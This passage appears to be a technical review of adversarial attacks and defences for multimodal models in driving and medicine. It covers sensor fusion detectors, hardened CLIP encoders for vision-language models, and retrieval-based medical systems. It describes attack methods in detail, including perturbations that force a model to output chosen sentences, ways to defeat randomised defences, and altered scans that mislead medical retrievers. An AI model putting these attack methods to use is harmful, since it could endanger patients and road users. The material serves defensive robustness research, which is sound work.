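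Models that combine cameras with radar depend on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such models on nuScenes. RADIANT and CRN detect objects in 3D, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs, four motion blurs and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The motion blurs imitate an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's stabiliser. The three radar perturbations gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones. Zhou and colleagues perturbed one sensor at a time and left the other clean. The table shows results for some of the strongest settings. Higher mAP and lower distance error are better.

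| Model and measure | Clean, camera test | Vertical motion blur | Clean, radar test | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, mAP | 36.3% | 27.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| CRN, mAP | 47.3% | 35.4% | 57.5% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| RC-PDA, distance error | 0.83 | 2.28 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | 2.04 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
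| DORN, distance error | 2.38 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.31 |

Blurring the camera image made Cam&mmWave's error five times as large, whereas wrong radar distances raised it by only 13%. Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors of this kind usually find candidate objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match one. This filters out most false radar points, but it also means the detector can't use radar to find objects the camera missed, as it should be able to with a backup sensor. RADIANT therefore resists radar attacks partly because it uses radar so little. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered its mAP by only one point.

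The drop of about 25% in the detectors' mAP may understate the danger, because Zhou and colleagues altered the images from only the front camera, one of six. At the strongest settings, seven of the eight perturbations left RADIANT with an mAP between 27.0% and 27.2%. If the score covers all six cameras, this narrow range suggests that the detector missed nearly everything in front of the car and that the remaining score came from the five unaltered views. A separate score for the front view would show whether this is correct.

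The comparison between sensors is also limited because a blur and a false radar point have no common scale, and none of the perturbations was optimised against the models. An attacker who chose false radar points to match real candidates in the image might do more damage. Zhou and colleagues tested no defence, so their results provide only a baseline for one.

### What adversarial training did to the fused models

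Wang and colleagues adversarially trained their detectors with one-step attacks. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 2 on a 0–255 scale and move each LiDAR point by up to 0.3 m. Some attacks covered the whole input, while others were limited to the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone could do with a physical object.

Training the early-fusion model against whole-image camera attacks cut its clean mAP on Waymo from 36.1% to 20.0%. It also made the model less robust to camera attacks than it was without any defence, except under very strong attacks, which defeated every model. The same training made late fusion more robust to whole-image attacks, but not to attacks within the boxes around cars.

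Whole-image camera training also made both fused models do much worse under LiDAR attacks. LiDAR training usually weakened resistance to camera attacks, though by less. Late fusion was again an exception, because training it on LiDAR attacks within the car boxes left its resistance to camera attacks almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues show the scores under attack as graphs, but they list the clean mAP of every variant on a second driving dataset, KITTI:

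| Attacks used in training | Camera only | LiDAR only | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.3% | 47.8% | 45.0% |
| Camera, whole image | 34.6% | – | 41.1% | 40.3% |
| Camera, cars only | 38.0% | – | 44.1% | 42.2% |
| LiDAR, all points | – | 25.9% | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| LiDAR, cars only | – | 27.4% | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| Both sensors, whole input | – | – | 42.4% | 40.5% |
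| Both sensors, cars only | – | – | 44.6% | 42.8% |

Every form of adversarial training lowered the clean score, though training on attacks limited to cars always lowered it less. The loss depended heavily on the dataset. Training on whole-image camera attacks lowered early fusion's clean score by 6.7 points on KITTI but by 16.1 on Waymo.

Part of the lost robustness is lost accuracy on clean data. A model that starts at 20.0% will score below one that starts at 36.1% under any mild LiDAR attack, even if the attack doesn't lower its score. Isolating the cross-sensor effect would require comparing the share of its clean score that each model keeps under attack. The training method is another possible cause, because training on one-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting. But the same kind of training made the camera-only detector more robust to whole-image attacks of up to 5 brightness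 steps, so the method can't be the whole explanation. The Waymo test set had only 202 frames, so small differences are unreliable.

Whole-image training may have made the late-fusion model overfit to an unrealistically strong attack that can alter every pixel. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for one example, in which the trained model drew a box that contained the car but was far larger than it. A box that large is a problem for a planner, which needs the position of the car's edges.

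Joint training, which attacks both sensors in every training step, helped only slightly. With it, early fusion withstood whole-image and whole-LiDAR attacks a little better than the undefended model, but late fusion still did worse than its undefended version under camera attacks. When the LiDAR attack moved only points on cars, every jointly trained model did worse than the undefended ones. The best joint training almost always used attacks limited to cars, even when the test attack covered the whole input.

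### A toy version of the cross-sensor effect

Suppose a model decides whether there is a car ahead by adding the evidence c from the camera and l from LiDAR, each with a weight:

$$s = w_c\,c + w_l\,l$$

With both weights at 0.5, a LiDAR attack that lowers l by 1 lowers the score by 0.5. Attacked camera inputs are less reliable during adversarial training, so the training might shift the weights to 0.1 for the camera and 0.9 for LiDAR. The same LiDAR attack would then lower the score by 0.9, or 1.8 times as much. A camera attack of the same size would lower it by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

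An attacker who can lower both c and l by 1 lowers the score by 1, both before and after training. As long as the weights add up to one, shifting them changes how much each sensor counts but doesn't reduce the effect of this attack. This could be one reason why joint training gained so little. To do better, a model has to find evidence within each sensor that is harder to alter.

The toy score explains only some of the results. It predicts that camera training would make camera attacks much weaker, but early fusion became more vulnerable to them. It also doesn't explain why clean accuracy fell, why early and late fusion behaved differently, or why LiDAR training didn't harm camera robustness. The weights are invented because Wang and colleagues did not measure how much each model relied on each sensor.

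Attacks of the same size aren't equivalent across sensors either, and their effect can even depend on how a model represents data from one sensor. Wang and colleagues also tested AVOD, which turns LiDAR points into an overhead map, and found it much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks than the YOLO models. They suggest that the overhead map preserves every shifted point, while filling gaps in a depth map smooths some of the shifts away. They had to halve the attack budget used in training to 0.15 m for AVOD.

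### How the combinations multiply

With n inputs, an attack or fault can affect any group of them, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 combinations:

| Inputs | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Camera and LiDAR | 3 |
| Four MRI sequences | 15 |
| Six cameras and one LiDAR | 127 |
| The same with five radars | 4,095 |

By the earlier count, training with ten PGD steps takes about 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. Attacking every combination of inputs separately in each training step would raise that to about 23 times for a model with two inputs and about 970 times for one with seven.

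In theory, one joint attack covers all the combinations. The attacker may change every input but can also leave any of them alone. The worst joint attack is therefore at least as damaging as the worst attack on any group S of inputs:

$$\max_{\delta_S} L \;\le\; \max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L$$

If training kept the loss low under the worst joint attack, the loss would be low under all the others too. One backward pass gives the gradients for every input, so a joint attack step takes about as much computation as a step against one sensor.

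In practice, PGD doesn't find the worst joint attack. At each step it changes nearly every value in every input, so the model almost never trains on a clean camera image that disagrees with attacked LiDAR data. PGD also optimises the camera perturbation to work alongside the LiDAR perturbation, and the most damaging attack on the camera alone may look quite different. Faults such as a dead camera fall outside the perturbation budget. Joint training left the late-fusion model weaker against camera attacks, which is consistent with this explanation, although Wang and colleagues did not test the cause.

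A compromise that takes less compute is to attack a random group of inputs in each training step, and sometimes none. Dong and colleagues do this with simulated faults. They damage the camera and LiDAR data independently, each with a probability of 30%, so 49% of the training examples stay clean, 42% have one damaged sensor and 9% have two. But each combination of attacked inputs gets less training as the number of inputs grows. If 100,000 training steps were spread evenly, each combination would come up about 790 times in a model with seven inputs, but only about 24 times in a model with twelve.

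### VARMAT: more training for the weaker input

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that some inputs are easier to attack than others. Their method, VARMAT, perturbs the features that the model computes from each input, not the raw input. This allows one rule for video, sound and text, in which the budget is a fraction λ of the size of the feature vector. The estimated rise in the loss is:

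$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \,\lVert \nabla_{x_m} L \rVert \,\lVert x_m \rVert$$

Here xₘ holds the features of input m, and wₘ is that input's share of the attack budget. The size of the gradient multiplied by the size of the features measures how vulnerable an input is. If the product is 6 for video and 2 for sound, an attacker should allocate more of the budget to video. Zhang and colleagues used this measure to build V-PGD, a stronger version of PGD.

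Each training step of VARMAT works like this:

1. Compute the size of the loss gradient for each input's clean features.
2. Attack the features of all the inputs with a single step, each within its own budget.
3. Take the loss on the attacked features and add a penalty proportional to the sum of the gradient sizes from step 1.
4. Update the weights to lower this total.

The most sensitive input has the largest gradient and contributes most to the penalty, so training does most to protect that input. Zhang and colleagues added VARMAT to FGSM-EP, a one-step training method that reuses information from earlier passes through the data, and the table shows the effect on three datasets. The attacks used a λ of 0.5.

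| Data | Clean, before | Clean, with VARMAT | V-PGD, before | V-PGD, with VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video, sound and text | 79.09% | 78.07% | 58.86% | 65.00% |
| Humour in video, sound and text | 64.27% | 62.76% | 47.73% | 54.54% |
| Digits as images and sound | 67.72% | 62.16% | 0.06% | 8.53% |

The study's largest gain was 22.21 points, on the humour data with another training method. Even the improved model failed more than 90% of the time on the digits.

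V-PGD is a better test than ordinary PGD because it exploits the differences between inputs. But it still follows gradients, and VARMAT's penalty makes gradients small, so part of the measured robustness could come from gradient masking. The attack also took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues don't report results for AutoAttack or any gradient-free attack, either of which would help rule out masking.

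Robustness in feature space doesn't guarantee robustness to a change that someone could make to a recording. In one of their experiments, a penalty on the full product, including the size of the features, was combined with FGSM-PCO, another one-step method. It gave 72.80% accuracy under PGD on the sentiment data, compared with 65.58% for VARMAT. When they moved the attack from the features to the model's inputs, its accuracy fell to 2.76%, while VARMAT kept 53.67%. VARMAT kept only 9.58% in the same test when they combined it with FGSM-RS, the simplest training method. None of the three datasets concerns medicine or driving.

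### Robust-MAIL: randomness for medical images

Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat (2026), in *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis*, combine adversarial training with randomness inside the network. Their model, Robust-MAIL, has a branch for each input and layers that exchange information between branches. It defends itself in four steps:

1. Fill some of the network's filters with random numbers instead of learned ones.
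2. Add random noise, scaled by learned weights, where the network decides which features to emphasise.
3. During training, compute a PGD attack against one random draw of the filters and noise.
4. Draw new filters and noise, then train the remaining weights on the attacked image.

At test time, the network also draws new random values after an attack, so the attacker has optimised the perturbation for a slightly different model. The table gives accuracy under attacks with a budget of 4/255. The middle columns compare Robust-MAIL with the best of six other defences under PGD.

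| Images | Best other defence, PGD | Robust-MAIL, PGD | Robust-MAIL, AutoAttack from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 60.8% | 65.6% | 78.6% |
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis | 86.2% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
| Mammograms | 52.3% | 54.3% | 70.5% |
| Tissue slides | 43.4% | 45.7% | 58.3% |
| Abdominal CT slices | 42.3% | 44.2% | 55.6% |
| Blood cells | 82.3% | 84.4% | 87.5% |

AutoAttack did less damage than PGD on every dataset, although it should be harder to withstand. Dhar and colleagues generated the AutoAttack images using a separate network, ResNet101, and then tested Robust-MAIL on them. This measures whether an attack transfers between models, but gives little evidence of how Robust-MAIL would perform against an attacker with access to the model itself.

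The PGD results have a similar weakness. Athalye and colleagues broke randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws, but Dhar and colleagues report no such attack. Without the random filters or the noise, accuracy under PGD was 0% on skin lesions, so almost all of the measured robustness depends on randomness that a suitable attack might average out. An attack with 20 draws at each of ten steps would need 200 gradient computations per image, which is practical for a test.

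Dhar and colleagues also report an odd PGD step size of 10/255. A budget of 4/255 gives each pixel a range only 8/255 wide, so every step would push the pixel to one edge of its range and never to a value in between. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the attack was weaker than usual.

These tests also do not show that one scan can back up another, because each of the six datasets contains only one kind of image. The study uses brain scans with four MRI sequences per patient, but only for outlining tumours and without an attack. A test for backup would attack one sequence and check whether the other three preserve the diagnosis.

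### Training with inputs missing

Modality dropout hides an input at random during training. Tests of RoboMap showed that it can teach a model to work without that input but can hurt performance when a sensor gives wrong data. It adds almost no computation because it doesn't require generating adversarial attacks.

According to Dong and colleagues, the detector CMT used this kind of training. In their test with thinned LiDAR, CMT scored an mAP of 32.6%, the best of six unmodified detectors, compared with 12.1% for BEVFusion. With all cameras blank, CMT's mAP fell from 70.1% to 62.0%, slightly below BEVFusion's. The detectors differ in design as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

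An attacked sensor also gives wrong data, but an image with an imperceptible perturbation looks normal, so the model gets no signal to switch to LiDAR. Dong and colleagues tested CMT on faults but not attacks, so their results don't show how it would handle such an image.

Missing-input training lets a car check for attacks by running the model once with both sensors and once with each alone, then comparing the answers. An attacker who controls only the camera can't change the LiDAR-only answer, so a successful attack would show up as a disagreement. The check takes three runs instead of one, and it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Single-sensor answers are also wrong more often on clean data, so many disagreements would be false alarms.

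### Repairing features around a finished detector

Retraining a whole detector is expensive, and a carmaker then has to validate it again. Dong and colleagues instead add a small module, the Post Fusion Stabilizer, between the fused features and the part of the detector that outputs boxes. The detector's own weights stay fixed. The module works on the overhead feature map in three stages:

1. It averages the map and predicts a correction to the scale and offset of each feature channel. This addresses changes that affect the whole scene, such as darkness.
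2. It estimates how reliable each location is. During training, the target is the share of LiDAR points that remain there after the simulated fault.
3. Two small networks predict what is missing, and a gate adds their output mainly where the reliability is low.

All three stages initially change almost nothing, so the detector keeps its original performance and the module learns only corrections that help. The module adds 3.3 million parameters and raises BEVFusion's running time from 70.9 to 76.6 ms.

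| Condition | BEVFusion | With the module | UniBEV | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 69.2% | 69.5% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Darkness | 58.8% | 63.2% | 55.4% | 58.9% |
| All cameras blank | 62.6% | 63.8% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| Most LiDAR beams lost | 12.1% | 17.5% | 25.6% | 33.8% |
| Sensors misaligned | 46.8% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 52.9% |

Dong and colleagues measured these mAP gains on the same eight kinds of fault they used for training, so the gains probably overstate the benefit on new faults. They also report that BEVFusion's NDS on clean data rose from 59.7 to 71.2, which is hard to believe when mAP rose by only 0.3 points. The baseline of 59.7 may be too low, because Zhuo and colleagues measured an NDS of 70.9 for a detector also called BEVFusion without any module.

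A more convincing test used real recordings, which Dong and colleagues collected by driving a car with one camera and a LiDAR through a city. They ran the module without further training, and BEVFusion's mAP rose from 32.87% to 35.33% by day and from 24.08% to 29.20% at night. The test had only 200 frames, but the larger gain at night matches the simulated results for darkness.

The study includes no adversarial attack. An attacker who has the module can compute gradients through it and the detector together. The attacker might even target the reliability estimate, because making a healthy area look unreliable could open the gate and let the module overwrite a real pedestrian. Running PGD on the combined system would show whether this happens.

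### A guarantee from random samples

A certified defence proves a limit on what any attack can do, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of the attacks used to test it. MMCert, a method from 2024, does this for models with several inputs. It runs the model many times, each time on a small random sample of each input's elements, such as pixels or laser points, and takes a vote. A run whose sample contains no altered elements gives the same answer as before the attack.

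A simplified version of the bound shows how this works. If each run sees a share a of the pixels and a share b of the laser points, and the attacker changes p pixels and q points, then approximately:

$$\text{share of votes the attack can change} \;\le\; 1-(1-a)^p\,(1-b)^q$$

If each run uses 1% of the camera pixels and 1% of the LiDAR points, an attacker who changes ten pixels and ten points can change at most 18% of the votes. If 80% of the runs voted for "pedestrian", at least 62% still do, so no attack of that size can alter the result. The bound covers attacks on the camera, on the LiDAR and on both at once, so the combinations don't need separate tests.

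Under the same formula, if a sticker covers 30 by 30 pixels, 99.99% of the runs would include at least one of its 900 pixels. The guarantee then disappears, although the model may still be right. It also disappears if an attacker changes every pixel by an imperceptible amount, because the bound depends on how many elements change, not by how much. Smaller samples would extend the guarantee but give the model less information. Speed is also an obstacle for cars, because 1,000 votes processed one after another would take 71 seconds at BEVFusion's 71 ms per run.

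### Scans combined with patient records

Many diagnoses depend on a scan together with the patient's age, symptoms and blood tests. Robust-MAIL's tests cover only images, and VARMAT's tests include text but no medical data. So neither study can show whether a patient's record would protect a diagnosis from an altered scan, or whether a false entry in the record could override an unaltered scan.

Such a test would first need a perturbation budget for records. Zhang and colleagues mention the tables in MIMIC, a hospital dataset, as an input without well-defined limits. An age can be wrong by a year, but a diagnosis code can't be slightly wrong. Perturbing the features instead of the record, as VARMAT does, would avoid the problem, but the perturbed features may not correspond to any possible record. A more realistic budget would limit how many entries an attacker can change and allow only plausible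 values.

Missing entries in medical records need different treatment from missing sensors. A camera usually fails for reasons unrelated to what is on the road, so hiding its images at random during training imitates real failures fairly well. Doctors order a blood test because they suspect something, so a missing test is also evidence about the patient. A model trained with randomly hidden tests may learn to ignore that evidence. Developers could instead hide entries in patterns that occur in real records, such as all the tests that a small clinic can't perform.

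Written reports can make a model look more robust than it is. A radiologist's report on a scan often states the diagnosis, so a model given both can copy the answer without using the image. Attacks on the scan would then have no effect, but the model would be useless for a new patient, whose scan nobody has read yet. A fair test would include only text that existed before the scan, and would measure accuracy with the scan attacked, with the text altered, with both changed and with the text removed.

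## Vision-language models in clinics and cars

A vision-language model takes an image with a written question and answers in text. A radiologist could ask one whether a scan shows fluid in the lungs, and a car could use one to describe a junction. Most defences for these models harden only the vision encoder, the part that turns the image into numbers. This can protect against small pixel changes, but not against misleading words in the image or in documents the model retrieves.

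### Why developers harden the encoder

Most of the studies below use LLaVA, an open model with three parts. The vision encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. A small projection layer converts the encoder's features into the format of word inputs, and a language model writes the answer. An attacker who alters pixels can affect the language model only through the encoder, so if the encoder's output barely changes, the answer should stay much the same.

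The encoder is also the smallest part worth attacking in training, with about 300 million parameters against the language model's 7 billion. The two process a similar number of inputs per image, so one attack step through the whole model takes roughly 24 times as much compute as a step through the encoder alone. Many vision-language models share the same CLIP encoder, so a developer can harden it once and swap it into all of them, provided they can still use its features.

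### Fine-tuning CLIP with and without labels

CLIP has a text encoder too, which turns a sentence into a vector that researchers can compare with the vector of an image. TeCoA, a method that Mao and colleagues published in 2023, uses this for supervised adversarial fine-tuning. It turns each class name k into a text vector tₖ and trains the image encoder φ on this loss:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\, t_k)/\tau\big)}$$

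Here cos is the cosine similarity, y is the correct class and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the classes. The attack moves the image away from the name of its correct class and towards the other class names, and training moves it back.

FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It compares the attacked image with the features that the original encoder, φ_org, gave the clean one:

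$$L_{\text{unsup}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \big\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so a low loss also means that clean images keep roughly their old features. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. TeCoA's loss does not keep features close to the old ones. It rewards only what separates the class names, so a red bus and a blue bus could end up with the same features. That would not hurt classification, but a caption could no longer give the bus's colour reliably.

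### AdPO: training with a small language model

Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *AdPO*, bring a language model into the training but keep it small. They attach the CLIP encoder to a language model of 450 million parameters, train only the encoder, and then move it into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. Each training step works like this:

1. Attack the image with ten PGD steps that push its features away from the original ones, as in FARE.
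2. Ask the small model to describe the clean image x and the attacked image x′. Treat the clean description, y₊, as preferred and the other, y₋, as rejected.
3. Update the encoder with this loss, in which π is the probability the current model gives to a description and π_ref is the probability before training:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_-|x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x')} \right)$$

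4. Add a second loss that raises the probability of the clean description when the model sees the attacked image.

The sigmoid σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. Step 4 is necessary because the preference loss only discourages the wrong description of an attacked image and doesn't teach the model the right one.

Liu and colleagues trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and tested LLaVA on 500 images per dataset, using 100-step Auto-PGD attacks at 4/255. The caption score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The other scores are percentage accuracies.

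| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Reading text, clean | Reading text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |

TeCoA and FARE were about equally robust, but TeCoA lost three times as much captioning performance on clean images. AdPO lost almost none and did clearly better under attack.

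Every hardened encoder lost the largest share of its clean accuracy on questions that require reading text in the image. FARE lost 14% of its clean accuracy on these questions, compared with 4% on ordinary ones. This training probably removes fine detail such as the strokes of letters. A carmaker would want to check for this loss on temporary road signs, and a hospital on the small markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right.

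Liu and colleagues also tried to force the model to output particular sentences, including one that began "This patient needs". All 100 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, while three succeeded with FARE and none with AdPO.

### What closeness to CLIP costs

AdPO and FARE both have to produce features that an existing language model can use. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits how robust such encoders can become.

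Two scans might be identical except that one has a lesion 6/255 brighter than the tissue around it. An image halfway between them is within 3/255 of both. If the original features of the two scans are a distance D apart, any encoder must place the halfway image's features at least D/2 from one of them. FARE's loss therefore can't reach zero on both scans. An encoder not anchored to the original features could bring the two scans' features closer together, which would make it more robust but less able to detect the lesion.

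Malik and colleagues instead took encoders that had already been adversarially trained at large scale, and trained LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with them. Their main candidates came from AdvXL, which, as described earlier, trained on attacked web images with captions. The table gives average scores on two caption datasets and four question datasets. The attack is a strengthened version of Auto-PGD at 8/255. It uses several correct answers as targets and attacks the most resistant images again at higher numerical precision.

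| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Small transformer, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G, web captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXL-CLIP-L, web captions only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
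| The same, with adversarial training of the language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

AdvXL-CLIP-L is the same size as the original CLIP encoder, so its lead doesn't come from extra capacity. AdPO also beat FARE in these tests, but Malik and colleagues found both weak against the strengthened attack.

The results don't isolate the effect of keeping an encoder close to CLIP, because the AdvXL encoders were also trained on far more attacked images than FARE was. The small transformer wasn't kept close to CLIP either, and it did worse than FARE. A cleaner test would fine-tune CLIP twice on the same images, with and without the constraint, and retrain the language model each time. Until someone does that, the safer reading is that adversarial training on a huge set of captioned images matters most, and that dropping the constraint lets developers use an encoder trained that way.

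Attacking the whole model in training helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left accuracy under the strengthened attack at zero. Malik and colleagues attribute this to fragile visual features. If the attacked features no longer carry the right information, the language model may learn to ignore the image. Even the robust encoder was better left fixed at this stage, since updating it as well cut the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

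### Predicting which encoder will transfer

Training a vision-language model just to find out whether an encoder suits it takes a lot of compute. Malik and colleagues therefore propose a quick test:

1. Freeze both the robust encoder φ_r and CLIP's encoder φ_c.
2. Train a single linear layer W that converts the robust features into CLIP's, by minimising 1 − cos(φ_c(x), W φ_r(x)).
3. Classify images by comparing the converted features with CLIP's text vectors for the class names.
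4. Repeat the classification under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255.

If a linear layer can recover CLIP's classes from the robust features under attack, those features probably contain the semantic information a language model needs. AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H did well on this test, while four encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did poorly.

The test agreed with the later results in LLaVA, but only three of those six encoders went into LLaVA. The comparison also left out AdvXL-CLIP-L, the encoder that Malik and colleagues chose for their main experiments. Results from three encoders can show that the test separates very good candidates from poor ones, but not whether it would rank two good ones correctly. A hospital could run the same test with a medical version of CLIP as the reference, since features that separate dog breeds may be of little use for detecting lung disease.

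### Extra computation at answer time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can make them write more. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made OpenAI's models more robust to many text attacks. It helped much less against image attacks, whose success rate fell only from 46% to 39% with the longest reasoning shown, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025).

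McDonald and colleagues suspected that the encoder was the obstacle. They tested several models on Attack-Bard, 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 per pixel to fool models other than the ones tested here. Each model answered either immediately or after reasoning for up to 500 tokens (word pieces). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Clean, at once | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, at once | Attacked, with reasoning |
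|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original encoder | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA, adversarially trained throughout | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 90 billion parameters | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

Reasoning raised the two hardened models' scores by about ten points on both clean and attacked images. The other models gained less on attacked images than on clean ones, and being larger did not help. The two largest models chose from 1,000 labels and the rest from 30, so the two groups' scores aren't directly comparable.

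In one example, the original LLaVA described an attacked picture of a bird as a person swimming. McDonald and colleagues then passed that description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a separate language model. It chose "seashore" with both short and long reasoning, because the description didn't mention a bird.

Reasoning added 9.5 points for FARE and 6.5 for the original encoder. The difference is suggestive but small, at six images out of 200. McDonald and colleagues call only the larger gain significant, but they don't test whether the two gains differ significantly.

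Their comparison on InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, is closer to a controlled experiment because only the encoder changes. They applied FARE to the encoder on four GPUs, using just two PGD steps per update. Then they made the original and hardened models reason for a fixed number of tokens, up to thousands per image, and averaged 30 runs. According to their graphs, longer reasoning significantly raised the hardened model's accuracy on attacked images but hardly changed the original's. On a picture of a weevil, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model mentioned a snout four times in its reasoning, concluded that there was none, and answered incorrectly.

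However, more robust models did not always benefit more from reasoning. Hardened versions that did best with a single reasoning token gained less from longer reasoning, possibly because training had already produced most of the possible improvement.

McDonald and colleagues also attacked models with full access to their weights. They prompted each model to trust an accompanying sentence over the image if the two conflicted, and the sentence gave the right answer. Repeating that sentence five times raised the number of attack steps needed against Delta2-LLaVA from about 25 to 63, at a very large attack budget of 64/255. For the original LLaVA, the number rose only from about 6 to 7. The pattern fits their explanation, but no clinic or car could use this defence because it requires having the right answer in advance.

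### How long the reasoning takes

McDonald and colleagues measure reasoning in tokens, and the time each token takes depends on the hardware. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, the 2,048 tokens of the weevil example take about 20 seconds. A radiologist could wait that long, but a car at 108 km/h would travel about 600 m in that time. The model could generate five tokens in the 50 ms between two camera frames. Long reasoning could still help a car with decisions that can wait, such as whether to leave the motorway before a storm.

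*Get RICH or Die Scaling* acknowledges that longer reasoning can also make models less robust. It cites *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), which found this effect when attackers could see the intermediate steps. A hospital that wants to show those steps to doctors would have to decide who else can read them.

Adding random noise to the image before the model processes it is much faster, and it helps when the image encoder is not already robust. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the performance of the original CLIP-based LLaVA under attack from near zero to about that of the robust models, with little loss on clean images, but added little when the encoder was already robust. Their attack averaged over the random noise, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended. They warn that the protection does not extend to fully adaptive attackers with full access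 to the system, so noise is a temporary measure for models that have not yet been hardened.

### Medical systems that retrieve documents

Some medical systems look up similar cases or reports before they answer. A retriever turns the scan into a vector, finds the documents whose vectors are closest and gives them to the language model. An altered scan can then lead to a wrong answer in two ways, because the language model may misread the image and the retriever may supply the wrong documents.

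In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked systems of this kind that wrote reports on pneumonia and diagnosed oedema (a build-up of fluid). They combined three medical retrievers with two language models, LLaVA and its medical version LLaVA-Med. The attacker could alter the scan but had no access to the system's internals. With suitable settings, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average.

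They then tested four defences that clean the image before the system uses it:

- Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel with fewer brightness levels.
- Random resizing changes the image's size by an unpredictable amount.
- ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the image with a neural network.
- DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model.

Shang and colleagues report that the attack stayed highly effective against all four defences. The 90% success rate is for the attack at well-chosen settings, and the rate under each defence may differ. The result suggests that cleaning the input isn't enough, even against an attacker who can't see inside the system.

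None of the four defences hardens an encoder, so an obvious next experiment is to try it. The experiment would have to include the retriever, which has its own image encoder, because an unprotected retriever would still give a hardened LLaVA-Med the wrong documents. FARE looks well suited because it needs no labels, so a hospital could use its own archive of scans. It also keeps features close to the original ones, which Malik and colleagues criticise, but here that closeness would save the hospital from recomputing the vectors of every stored document.

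### Training medical models on attacked scans

Two recent projects train the medical model itself on attacked images. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) introduces medical vision-language models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Its adversarially robust variant gets an extra round of fine-tuning on attacked images from FracAtlas, a collection of X-rays for finding fractures. The team left FracAtlas out of its test benchmark to find out whether robustness learned on one kind of image carries over to other kinds and specialties. Medical experts also graded a sample of the 72-billion-parameter variant's written answers.

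The question is useful because no hospital can generate attacks for every scanner and specialty. If the team generated the attacks only once, before fine-tuning, the method has the same weakness as the driving studies that stored their attacked images. The important test is to attack the finished model using images from a specialty that had no attacked images in the training data.

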